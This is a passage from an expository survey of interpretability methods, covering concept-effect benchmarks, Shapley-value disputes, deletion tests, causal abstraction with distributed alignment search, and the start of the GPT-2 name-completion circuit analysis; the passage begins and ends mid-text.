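| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews that differ in the aspect | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts the output from all four labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | Measures how sensitive the output is to a direction in the activations that stands for the concept | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
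| ConceptSHAP | Divides the prediction among the concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | Trains a second model whose activations lack the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | Removes whatever linear classifiers can use to detect the concept | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Most of the methods did not beat the matched review. S-Learner had a lower L2 error than the matched review, and INLP was about as accurate as it on direction. On GPT-2, however, INLP's cosine error was 1.00, the same as guessing. TCAV, CausaLM and INLP were worse than a random guess at estimating the size of an effect.

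The comparison was somewhat uneven. The matched review and S-Learner use predicted labels for all four aspects and the direction of the edit, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP use neither. CausaLM and INLP can estimate only the effect of removing a concept from a review, not of changing it from negative to positive. Still, a comparable review would have been a better guide to how improved service would change a rating than most of the methods that examine activations. Neither the matched review nor S-Learner uses anything inside the model, so a low error on this test does not mean a method has described the model's computation.

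None of the methods had trained on CEBaB's edits. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes explainers that do learn from them.

### Why natural reviews mislead

Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so a method that compares natural reviews can attribute some of the service's effect to the food. Suppose a model adds two stars for good food and one for good service, and that 80% of reviews that praise the food also praise the service, compared with 20% of reviews that criticise the food. CONEXP subtracts the average output for bad food from the average for good food and gets 2 + 1 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 2.6 stars, whereas editing only what a review says about the food would change the model's rating by 2 stars.

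The same arithmetic can assign importance to a feature the model does not use. Goyal and colleagues showed this with pictures of a single coloured bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar nevertheless did not change the network's answer, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0.

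S-Learner avoids part of the problem by fitting all four aspects together, which separates the effect of the food from that of the service. This requires some natural reviews in which the labels for food and service differ, and a label for anything else that varies with them and affects the rating. CEBaB has no label for price, for instance, so S-Learner's estimate for food could still include an effect of good value.

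### The dispute over Shapley values

Correlated features are also central to a long dispute over Shapley values, a widely used method from game theory for dividing a prediction among a model's input features. The method adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each feature the average change in the output when it is added. This requires the model's output when only some features are known, so one has to decide what to put in place of the missing ones.

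The loan model decides by postcode alone, and income matches postcode for 98% of applicants. If an applicant has a high income and a favoured postcode but we know only the income, we can fill in postcodes typical of people with high incomes, which keeps the correlation, or postcodes typical of all applicants, which breaks it.

| Known features | Average output, correlation kept | Average output, correlation broken |
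|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Postcode | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Credit to income** | **0.24** | **0** |
| **Credit to postcode** | **0.26** | **0.50** |

With the correlation kept, income raises the output by 0.48 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its credit is the average, 0.24. Income therefore gets almost half of the total credit, even though the model does not use it.

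Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example, in which two features always agree, to argue for breaking the correlation. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number typed into the program. The real income may well be related to the postcode, but a tester can change the typed number without changing anything else. Breaking the correlation is therefore an intervention on the program's inputs, and it requires no knowledge of how income and postcode affect each other in the world. Janzing and colleagues also note that SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, broke correlations in practice, although its designers' theory required keeping them. The designers treated this as a convenient approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think it was correct and warn against attempts to "improve" it.

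They supported their view with experiments on linear models, in which the version that breaks correlations came closer to the true contributions. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what Shapley values with broken correlations give for a linear model. The result therefore supports their view only if one accepts that definition.

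Their opponents object that filling in features independently can create impossible inputs, such as a person with the height of a toddler and the weight of an adult. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland argued that such a test evaluates the model at points that never occur in real data, and can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features. Training does little to constrain the model's behaviour at these points, so that behaviour may have no bearing on any real decision. Keeping the correlations avoids impossible inputs, but it requires estimating how every group of features depends on every other, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names as the method's disadvantage.

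Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that one should break the correlations to explain a particular model but keep them to learn about the world from a model. They tested both halves of this claim. For the first, they trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict who would default, then set each applicant's features to the average one by one, in order of importance. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from Shapley values with broken correlations, because keeping the correlations gave some credit to features that the model barely used.

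For the second half, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Here, the ranking that kept correlations found more of the 40 genes, because it assigned importance to genes the model had left out. Keeping correlations can also help an auditor notice that a model relies on stand-ins for a feature its designers deliberately excluded, such as ethnicity.

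On this view, an explanation that keeps the correlations, and so gives income 0.24 in the loan example, is unfaithful to the model, though it may be useful for learning about applicants. A third proposal, in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), also uses interventions but lets them affect other features as they would in the real world. If a higher income leads people to move to favoured postcodes, income then gets some credit for approvals. This helps an applicant who wants to know what a pay rise would do, but it doesn't isolate what the program uses.

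### Deleting parts of an input

The objection to impossible inputs is stronger against deletion tests, which remove the words or pixels that are important according to an explanation and measure how much the model's performance drops. Half a sentence, or a photograph covered in grey squares, is unlike anything in most models' training data. Patching can cause a similar problem inside a network by producing activations that never occur on natural inputs.

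In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much removing pixels lowers a classifier's accuracy simply by making the images unfamiliar. Their classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliarity of the altered images rather than the loss of useful information.

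Remove and retrain (ROAR) deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important in each training and test image, trains new classifiers on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. Deleting pixels according to a good ranking should lower accuracy faster than deleting them at random. Many popular methods did no better than random deletion. Only two clearly did better, and both combine many noisy estimates.

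ROAR has limits, some of which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It tests a retrained classifier rather than the one being explained. If two regions of a picture contain the same information, the new classifier can learn to use whichever remains, so deleting a region that the original relied on may have no effect. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry explanations.

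Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that Hooker and colleagues identified a real problem but gave the wrong reason for it. For a given trained model, they argue, the cause of the drop is clear, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed. How the model would have behaved if it had been trained on such inputs is a question about a different model.

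Their own objection is that the result depends on accidents of training. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then tests it by replacing each word with BERT's placeholder for a missing word. The placeholder never appeared in that training, so the model's response to it depends largely on its random starting values and settings. Every importance score in the test is a comparison with that arbitrary response, but people who read the score expect it to show what the model learned from its data.

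Hase and colleagues therefore train the model to handle deletions by adding, for each training text, a copy with the same label and only 5% to 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Testers can then check individual explanations of the model that will actually be used, which ROAR does not allow. But the developer has to choose this method before training, so it cannot help an auditor who receives a finished model. The resulting model may also rely on different words than an ordinarily trained one would. Even in their corrected tests, only a method they had designed themselves consistently found better explanations than random search.

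### Texts from a known causal model

The Shorebreak pair shows how a human edit can go wrong with no known right answer to check it against. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by specifying in advance how its texts are generated, starting with a structural causal model in which each concept depends on certain others and on random noise. A language model then turns the resulting values into a text, using a sample document and a description of the supposed writer. The three datasets cover disease diagnosis, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence.

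To produce a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one concept, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have the language model generate the text again with the same noise, sample document and writer. This measures a different effect from CEBaB, where editors were asked to change one aspect of a review, such as the food, and leave the others alone. In a causal model where education affects work experience, changing a candidate's education also changes their experience, and the measured effect includes both. An explanation could be right about this combined effect and wrong about the effect of changing one aspect alone, or the reverse.

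Toker and colleagues also introduced order-faithfulness, which measures whether an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes. It suits methods whose importance scores have no natural unit. Across five models, the best methods compared a text with similar existing ones, using a model trained on the same dataset to judge similarity. Using a matched review had also worked well in CEBaB. Toker and colleagues still found substantial room for improvement.

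The datasets can test models as well as explanations. Models trained on the CVs tracked the effects built into the data, whereas GPT-4o and some other general-purpose models responded very little to changes in demographic concepts such as race. Toker and colleagues suggest that this may be due to later training to reduce bias.

### Gradual edits to images

Most of these tests compare two versions of an input, which can miss an effect that rises and then falls. Penzel and Denzler give an example in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, a paper for the 2026 WACV computer vision conference. As a young man's hair turns from brown to grey to white, a model that guesses ages might guess a higher age while the hair greys, then a lower one once it looks like bleached blond. Comparing only brown with white would suggest that hair colour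 hardly matters.

They edited images with a model that follows written instructions, increasing the strength of the instruction step by step. Their score is the average absolute change in the classifier's output per step. Random fluctuations also raise this score, so they compared it with the scores from 10,000 shuffles of the step order.

One experiment compared three classifiers trained to tell cats from dogs. The first was trained on ordinary pictures, the second on only dark cats and light dogs, and the third on only light cats and dark dogs. Gradually darkening the fur of a light dog changed the answers of both biased classifiers but not that of the ordinary one. Yet the scores for this picture were close, at 0.0099 for the ordinary classifier and about 0.011 for the other two. The average scores were further apart when the fur of all the dark cats in the test set was edited from dark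 to light (0.0015 for the ordinary classifier, against 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones). The score is therefore easier to interpret alongside a record of whether the answer changed.

Penzel and Denzler also tested whether the score could identify the pictures on which an edit would change the classifier's answer. For the classifier that had learned from dark cats, the score was right 84% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of six established methods that highlight the important regions of an image. For four classifiers of skin lesions, it was right 93% to 96% of the time, and no other method exceeded about 80%. However, Penzel and Denzler calculate their score from the classifier's outputs during the same edit, so it reflects the answer more directly than a map of important regions does.

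In one well-known set of skin-lesion images, coloured patches appear beside harmless moles, and a classifier can learn to treat a patch as evidence that a mole is harmless. Penzel and Denzler blended such patches into pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, without needing an image generator. A classifier trained on the biased images then classified the melanomas as harmless.

### Language models as editors

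CEBaB's editors received 25 cents per edit, or roughly $3,200 for all the edited reviews. That is affordable for short restaurant reviews, but rewriting a medical history while keeping it consistent takes longer and may require an expert. A language model can write such edits in large numbers, or produce one when someone asks for an explanation. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) explains a model's output by how much it changes when the text is edited this way, and uses CEBaB's human edits as the standard for judging these explanations.

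The main risk is that the editor may reproduce correlations from the natural data it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues noted in 2019 that an image generator asked for a bicycle might also add a car, because the two often appear together. Similarly, a language model asked to make the food worse in a review might also make the waiter ruder. The tester would then attribute part of the service's effect to the food, which is the error the edits were meant to prevent. Penzel and Denzler accept that their image editor has this problem and include examples of failed edits. Their main safeguard is that people can look at the pictures, but checking thousands of long CVs for unintended changes would take much of the labour that the language model saved.

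In LIBERTy, such a change does not count as an error, because the language model is part of the process that defines the correct answer. If the model writes in a more confident tone when the candidate has more experience, the effect of that tone counts as part of the effect of experience. Toker and colleagues turn off random sampling, so the same instructions always produce the same text, but a small change in the instructions can still alter wording that has nothing to do with the concept. The measured effects are exact for these synthetic texts but may not hold for CVs that people write, so Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold.

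## Swapping activations to test whether a network runs a proposed algorithm

Editing a review can show how strongly a model's rating depends on the food, but not how the model arrives at the rating. Two models can give the same output for every input but compute it in different steps. To test a claim about the steps, a researcher can write it as a small causal model and specify which part of the network represents each variable. The researcher then replaces a variable's value in the small model with its value from another input, makes the matching swap in the network's activations, and checks whether both swaps have the same effect on the output. If they always do, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

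### Two ways to add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this method with a network that adds three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*. The network might add *a* and *b* first, store the result and then add *c*, or it might start with *b* and *c* and then add *a*. Both hypotheses predict the right total for all 1,000 possible inputs, so running the network unaltered can't distinguish between them.

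The researcher begins by writing each hypothesis as a causal model with one stored variable:

S = *a* + *b*, *y* = S + *c*

T = *b* + *c*, *y* = *a* + T

The researcher next specifies an alignment map, which assigns each variable in the causal model to a part of the network. The inputs and output correspond directly, but for the stored sum the researcher has to propose a location L, such as a group of neurons in the middle layer.

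The researcher then makes the same swap in both models, for example with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 0, 7) as the source. In the *a* + *b* model, S takes its source value of 4 and *c* stays at 3, so the output is 7. In the *b* + *c* model, T takes its source value of 7 and *a* stays at 1, so the output is 8. The researcher also swaps the activation at L in the network and reads the output.

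| Network's output after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 6 | L has no effect on the total |
| 7 | L holds *a* + *b* |
| 8 | L holds *b* + *c* |
| 11 | L holds everything the output depends on |

The network can output 6 even if L contains *a* + *b*, because it may not use the sum, just as the loan model encoded income without using it.

One pair of inputs is not enough, because the two hypotheses sometimes predict the same output. With (2, 5, 4) as the source, for example, both predict 10. If L holds *a* + *b*, the hypothesis that it holds *b* + *c* will still predict the right answer for 6.7% of random pairs. A wrong hypothesis can score above zero, and its score can be much higher when the network has only two possible answers.

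### The formal condition and its graded form

For the *a* + *b* hypothesis to be exactly right, the two models must agree for every base input *x* and every source input *s*:

A(*x*, with S as in *s*) = N(*x*, with L as in *s*)

Here A is the small causal model and N is the network. Checking this for three digits takes a million swaps. A and N must also give the same outputs when no activations are swapped.

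The general definition covers any intervention *i* on the parts of the network that stand for variables. If τ is the translation from the network's states to the small model's, the condition is

τ(N under *i*, run on *x*) = A under τ(*i*), run on τ(*x*)

Intervening in the network and then translating the result must lead to the same state as translating first and then intervening in the small model. The small model is readable because it can leave out most of the network's parts and connections.

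Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition for every pair, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) instead. This score depends on which inputs and swaps the researcher samples. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes stating that choice as part of the claim and reporting confidence intervals with the score.

### Logical inference in BERT

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a logic task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The dataset's designers had computed the correct answers with a tree-shaped algorithm that compares matching words, combines the results into relations between phrases, and then works out the relation between the sentences. Geiger and colleagues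 could therefore test whether a network trained on this data had learned a similar algorithm.

The experiment used the hardest version of the task, in which the training set contains just enough information for a simple symbolic model to solve the test set. BERT answered 88% of the test questions correctly, while a simpler network, an LSTM, answered 46%.

The algorithm has 14 intermediate steps, and the researchers tested each as a separate hypothesis. One was that BERT computes how the objects of the two sentences relate (for example, that every odd idea is an idea) and uses this relation in its answer. They took 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly and swapped activations at each location for all one million ordered pairs. They looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer.

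For almost every step of the proposed algorithm, the researchers found a location in BERT where the hypothesis held for a substantial group of examples. The groups were much smaller in the LSTM. The best location for the relation between the objects was in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective describing the first sentence's object. Probes could detect this relation almost everywhere they looked, but swaps showed that the network used it at only a few locations.

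Two features of the study weaken this result. A group needed only one swap that should change the answer, so a large group could consist mostly of swaps that should leave it unchanged. The researchers had also trained both networks to label the relations between matching phrases, and without this training BERT's accuracy fell to 55%. It is therefore unsurprising that BERT represents these relations, but the swaps add evidence that it uses them to answer questions about whole sentences.

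### Variables spread across neurons

The 2021 method looks for a separate group of neurons for each variable, so it can miss a variable that shares its neurons with another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1:

h1 = 0.94*x*1 − 0.34*x*2, h2 = 0.34*x*1 + 0.94*x*2, answer yes if h1 + h2 > 1.8

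The network answers every input correctly. Suppose a researcher proposes that h1 holds the first input and h2 the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's h1 with the source's should then produce a yes. But the source's h1 is 0.60 and the base's h2 is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network answers no. This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs, but it shows that the claim is not exactly right.

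The problem lies in the choice of neurons as units. The two neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains some of both. Rotating the activations back gives two new coordinates:

y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 = *x*1, y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2 = *x*2

If the researcher swaps y1 and then converts the result back into values for h1 and h2, all 16 pairs give the predicted answer.

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a layer with thousands of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation and reserves some of the new coordinates for the variable. It rotates the base and source activations, copies the reserved coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its run. It then compares the output with the small model's prediction for the same swap and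 adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the predicted output more likely.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such swaps, which replace the rule for a whole group of neurons instead of fixing single neurons at chosen values. They also used the theory to describe many other methods, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering.

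The first test of DAS used a task from psychology. A small network received two pairs of objects and had to output true if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for the hypothesis that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

It also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence entailed another when the two differed in a single word. The hypothesis was that the model stored whether one word entailed the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But Geiger and colleagues found that the stored information could be split into two parts, one for each word. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so even a perfect score did not mean that the model stored the relation itself. In the puzzle network, the stored judgements did not split in this way.

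### Alpaca's price comparisons

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model with seven billion parameters. The task was to say yes if a price fell within a given range and no otherwise. Prices ran from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars, and ranges were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars wide. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. Their version of DAS learned both the rotation and how many coordinates each variable needed. They ran it at seven layers and at each position from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and reported the best of three attempts.

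| Hypothesis | What Alpaca stores | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Two boundaries | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | Both limits together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

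Suppose the range is 2.00 to 6.00 dollars, the base price is 1.00, and the source price is 3.00. The answer for the base price is no. According to the one-boundary hypothesis, the swap replaces Alpaca's stored value with one indicating that the price is above the lower limit. Since 1.00 is also below the upper limit, the answer should change to yes.

Both boundary hypotheses scored much higher than the other two. They are compatible, because a model that checks both limits also checks the lower one. The scores were highest around layer 10 at positions shortly after the price, and in later layers at the end of the prompt. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca compares the price with the limits soon after reading it, then copies the results to the position from which it answers. Where DAS succeeded, each variable took up only 5% to 10% of the available dimensions.

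The evidence against the midpoint and whole-range hypotheses is weaker because the range appears in the prompt before the price, and the search covered almost none of the positions before the price. Alpaca could have stored the midpoint there without the researchers finding it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search does not prove that a variable is absent.

They also checked whether a rotation learned in one setting worked in others. They trained it for the one-boundary hypothesis on the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51, where the IIA was 0.95, as high as on the original range. For the two-boundary hypothesis, the IIA was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text to the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the changed answer words, the rotation worked less well in the last few layers, where Alpaca probably chooses the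 word for its answer.

As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the same search on an untrained model of the same design, which could not do the task at all. The best IIA in its first layer was 69%, barely above the 66% it would get by always giving the most common answer. When they tested the same rotation under the changed conditions, or on another untrained model, the IIA fell to 0%.

### With a free choice of map, almost any algorithm fits

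DAS learns its alignment map from the hypothesis it is meant to test, so a flexible enough map might make a false hypothesis succeed. An invented addition network shows how. One layer has three units, and the output uses only the first and third:

u1 = *a* + *b*, u2 = *b*, u3 = *c*, *y* = u1 + u3

Swapping u1 confirms the *a* + *b* hypothesis for every pair of inputs. The network never adds *b* and *c*, but a researcher can describe the same three activations with different coordinates, T = u2 + u3, *a* = u1 − u2 and *b* = u2. Copying T from (4, 0, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives T = 7, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The corresponding activations are u1 = 3, u2 = 2 and u3 = 5, so the output is 8, as the *b* + *c* hypothesis predicts. This works for every pair because the new coordinates take *b* from u2, which the network does not use, so both hypotheses have an IIA of 100% in the same layer.

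Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. Their theorem allows any reversible map within each layer and makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
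3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and has enough successive steps, to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as all swapped values come from runs on real inputs.

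The second and third assumptions let the map carry out the algorithm itself. Because each activation identifies its input, the map can calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm for that input. After a swap, it can return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The network only has to turn that activation into an output.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost always holds for untrained transformers, ignoring rounding. They concede that the third can fail in theory, but argue that in practice language models can produce every word in their vocabulary. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already reported that several algorithms can fit the same network, and the theorem suggests that this is normal when the maps are unrestricted.

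The theorem proves that a map exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They began with the matching puzzle on which DAS had scored 100%. With rotations, the IIA for judging the pairs separately was much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to indicate where the network stored this information. With the more flexible maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and the difference between layers disappeared. These maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained versions of the network.

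In practice, the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained could not fit every algorithm. One hypothesis, that the network merely copies the first object and works everything else out in one step, remained at about 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their maps were too small to fit it, since the network does seem to retain the object's identity.

They also used Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes and at many stages of training. The task was to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm stores whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA and uses this to choose between the two names. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet the flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The maps could also fit the algorithm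 to the trained models that had not learned the task, though less well.

An untrained network with an IIA of 100% still does not satisfy the formal condition, because its unaltered outputs are wrong. The 100% score also shows that the swapped coordinates contain more than the order of the names. If they contained only the order, swapping them between base and source sentences with the same order would change nothing, and the answer would still be wrong. Checking the network's ordinary accuracy reveals this problem, but it does not help with the networks in the theorem, which already give the right answers.

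### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as the rotations that DAS uses. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply to linear maps, so it does not directly undermine the Alpaca study. Their own results also somewhat support the restriction. As the largest Pythia model learned the name task, starting around training step 3,000, the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability. The most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout, even before training began.

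The restriction is only justified if networks encode the relevant variables linearly. This may often be true, because later layers can easily read linearly stored information. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols in a clearly non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, though researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one. Sutter and colleagues describe a "non-linear representation dilemma", in which linear maps can miss real structure but there is no principled way to decide how much more flexibility to allow.

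Linear maps can mislead as well. The map that matched the addition network to *b* + *c* was linear. A rotation cannot match it exactly, because rotations cannot stretch or skew the space. But if the unused unit held 10*b* instead of *b*, a rotation would bring every output within 0.2 of the prediction, close enough to match after rounding. The rotation used on Alpaca is a table of 16.8 million numbers, so it is also very flexible. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which may mean that the map had learned part of the task. Wu and colleagues reported an IIA of 0.71 on questions that Alpaca answered wrongly. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly misses the right answer, but some of that score could come from the map.

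Restricting the map therefore answers the theorem but does not exclude every false match.

### Testing the map on new kinds of input

Another reply is to test the map on inputs that differ in kind from its training examples. Ordinary held-out examples are not enough, since Sutter and colleagues used them and their flexible maps still passed. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the IIA was low. The rotation that Wu and colleagues found in an untrained model also failed this kind of test, while the rotations they found in Alpaca kept working.

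This is the most useful reply in practice because it catches maps that fit the training examples instead of the network's own method. It does not refute the theorem, which guarantees a map that works for every input, including new ones. But Sutter and colleagues describe that map as a form of extreme overfitting. It depends on complete information about the network and its activations, and the theorem gives no reason to think it could be learned from a sample.

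Researchers have to judge how different the new inputs should be. If a map works for one set of names and fails for another, it might be spurious, or the network might treat the two sets differently. Researchers can look for other evidence, such as whether the network's accuracy also falls on the inputs where the map fails.

### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

In the third reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but question what follows from it. They place it in an older debate about what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. Some early accounts required only a mapping from the system's states to those of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are so easy to find that almost any object would count as running almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the same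 causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues read Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of the objection, because the mappings in the theorem also meet this causal requirement.

Geiger and colleagues are still willing to say that the network implements every one of these algorithms, because someone who has the map can change one of the algorithm's variables, leave the others alone, and get the predicted output. If causal explanation requires only this kind of control, the explanation is complete.

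They deny, however, that every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour well. They describe a circuit for the matching puzzle in which one unit records whether the first pair matches and another works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No unit records whether the second pair matches, but that fact can be recovered by comparing the two units. With a complicated enough set of interventions, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that judges each pair separately. Geiger and colleagues share the intuition that this algorithm does not explain how the circuit solves the puzzle.

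They think the intuition comes from what people want explanations for. Researchers want to predict what a system will do with untried inputs, after further training, or on a task with no sharp boundaries, and they rarely care about a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same method should work for arrows. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the system itself connects new inputs to the right variables, and a contrived map gives no reason to expect that.

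Defending causal abstraction this way means conceding most of what Sutter and colleagues claim. If the map is unrestricted, a perfect IIA shows only that someone could control the network in the algorithm's terms, which is not enough to establish causal faithfulness. Their argument does give a reason to test maps on new kinds of input, which would otherwise look like a practical precaution. They do not say which maps to allow, and expect the answer to depend on the system and the task.

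The Alpaca result holds up fairly well by this standard, because its maps were rotations and worked with new ranges, added text and different answer words. Wu and colleagues accept that other algorithms could also be correct, even if theirs scored perfectly.

The invented addition network is a harder case. Its map is linear and would work just as well for numbers far larger than any the researcher had tried, so neither requiring a simple map nor testing new inputs would rule out *b* + *c*. The match can be recognized as false because it depends on u2, a unit that a researcher can set to any value without changing the output. Makelov and colleagues have described a similar illusion in language models, where patching a direction can change the answer partly through activity that the model does not normally use.

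## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small: one circuit, many scores

In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Circuit researchers usually start with a behaviour, find the components that produce it, and then work out what each one does. They claim that the resulting circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections, carries out the behaviour. The most studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers test it.

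### The task and the heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

They measured the model's performance by its logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name scored higher than the other name in 99.3% of sentences, but this comparison is lenient because it ignores every other word. The right name's average probability was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*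 (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% on its own sentences.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Each head gives every earlier word a weight, called attention, and copies information from those words in proportion to their weights.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
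| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to find where "John" appeared before |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Raise Mary's logit if the Name Movers are missing |

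Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They paired each sentence with a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. They then replaced one head's output with its value from the second sentence, but only along the direct route from that head to a chosen destination. Routes through other heads kept their original values. If the logit difference fell, the head had been contributing to it through that direct route.

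Wang and colleagues first patched the paths from heads to the output. Patching any of three heads caused a large fall in the logit difference. These heads' average attention to the right name was 0.59. They also seemed to copy whatever name they attended to, because that name ranked among the top five words in their output more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call these heads Negative Name Movers and speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

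The next destination was the part of the Name Movers' calculation that sets where they attend. Four earlier heads mattered here, and when the researchers patched them, the Name Movers paid more attention to "John". To find out what these S-Inhibition heads pass on, the researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. They found two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. The logit difference was roughly

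2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

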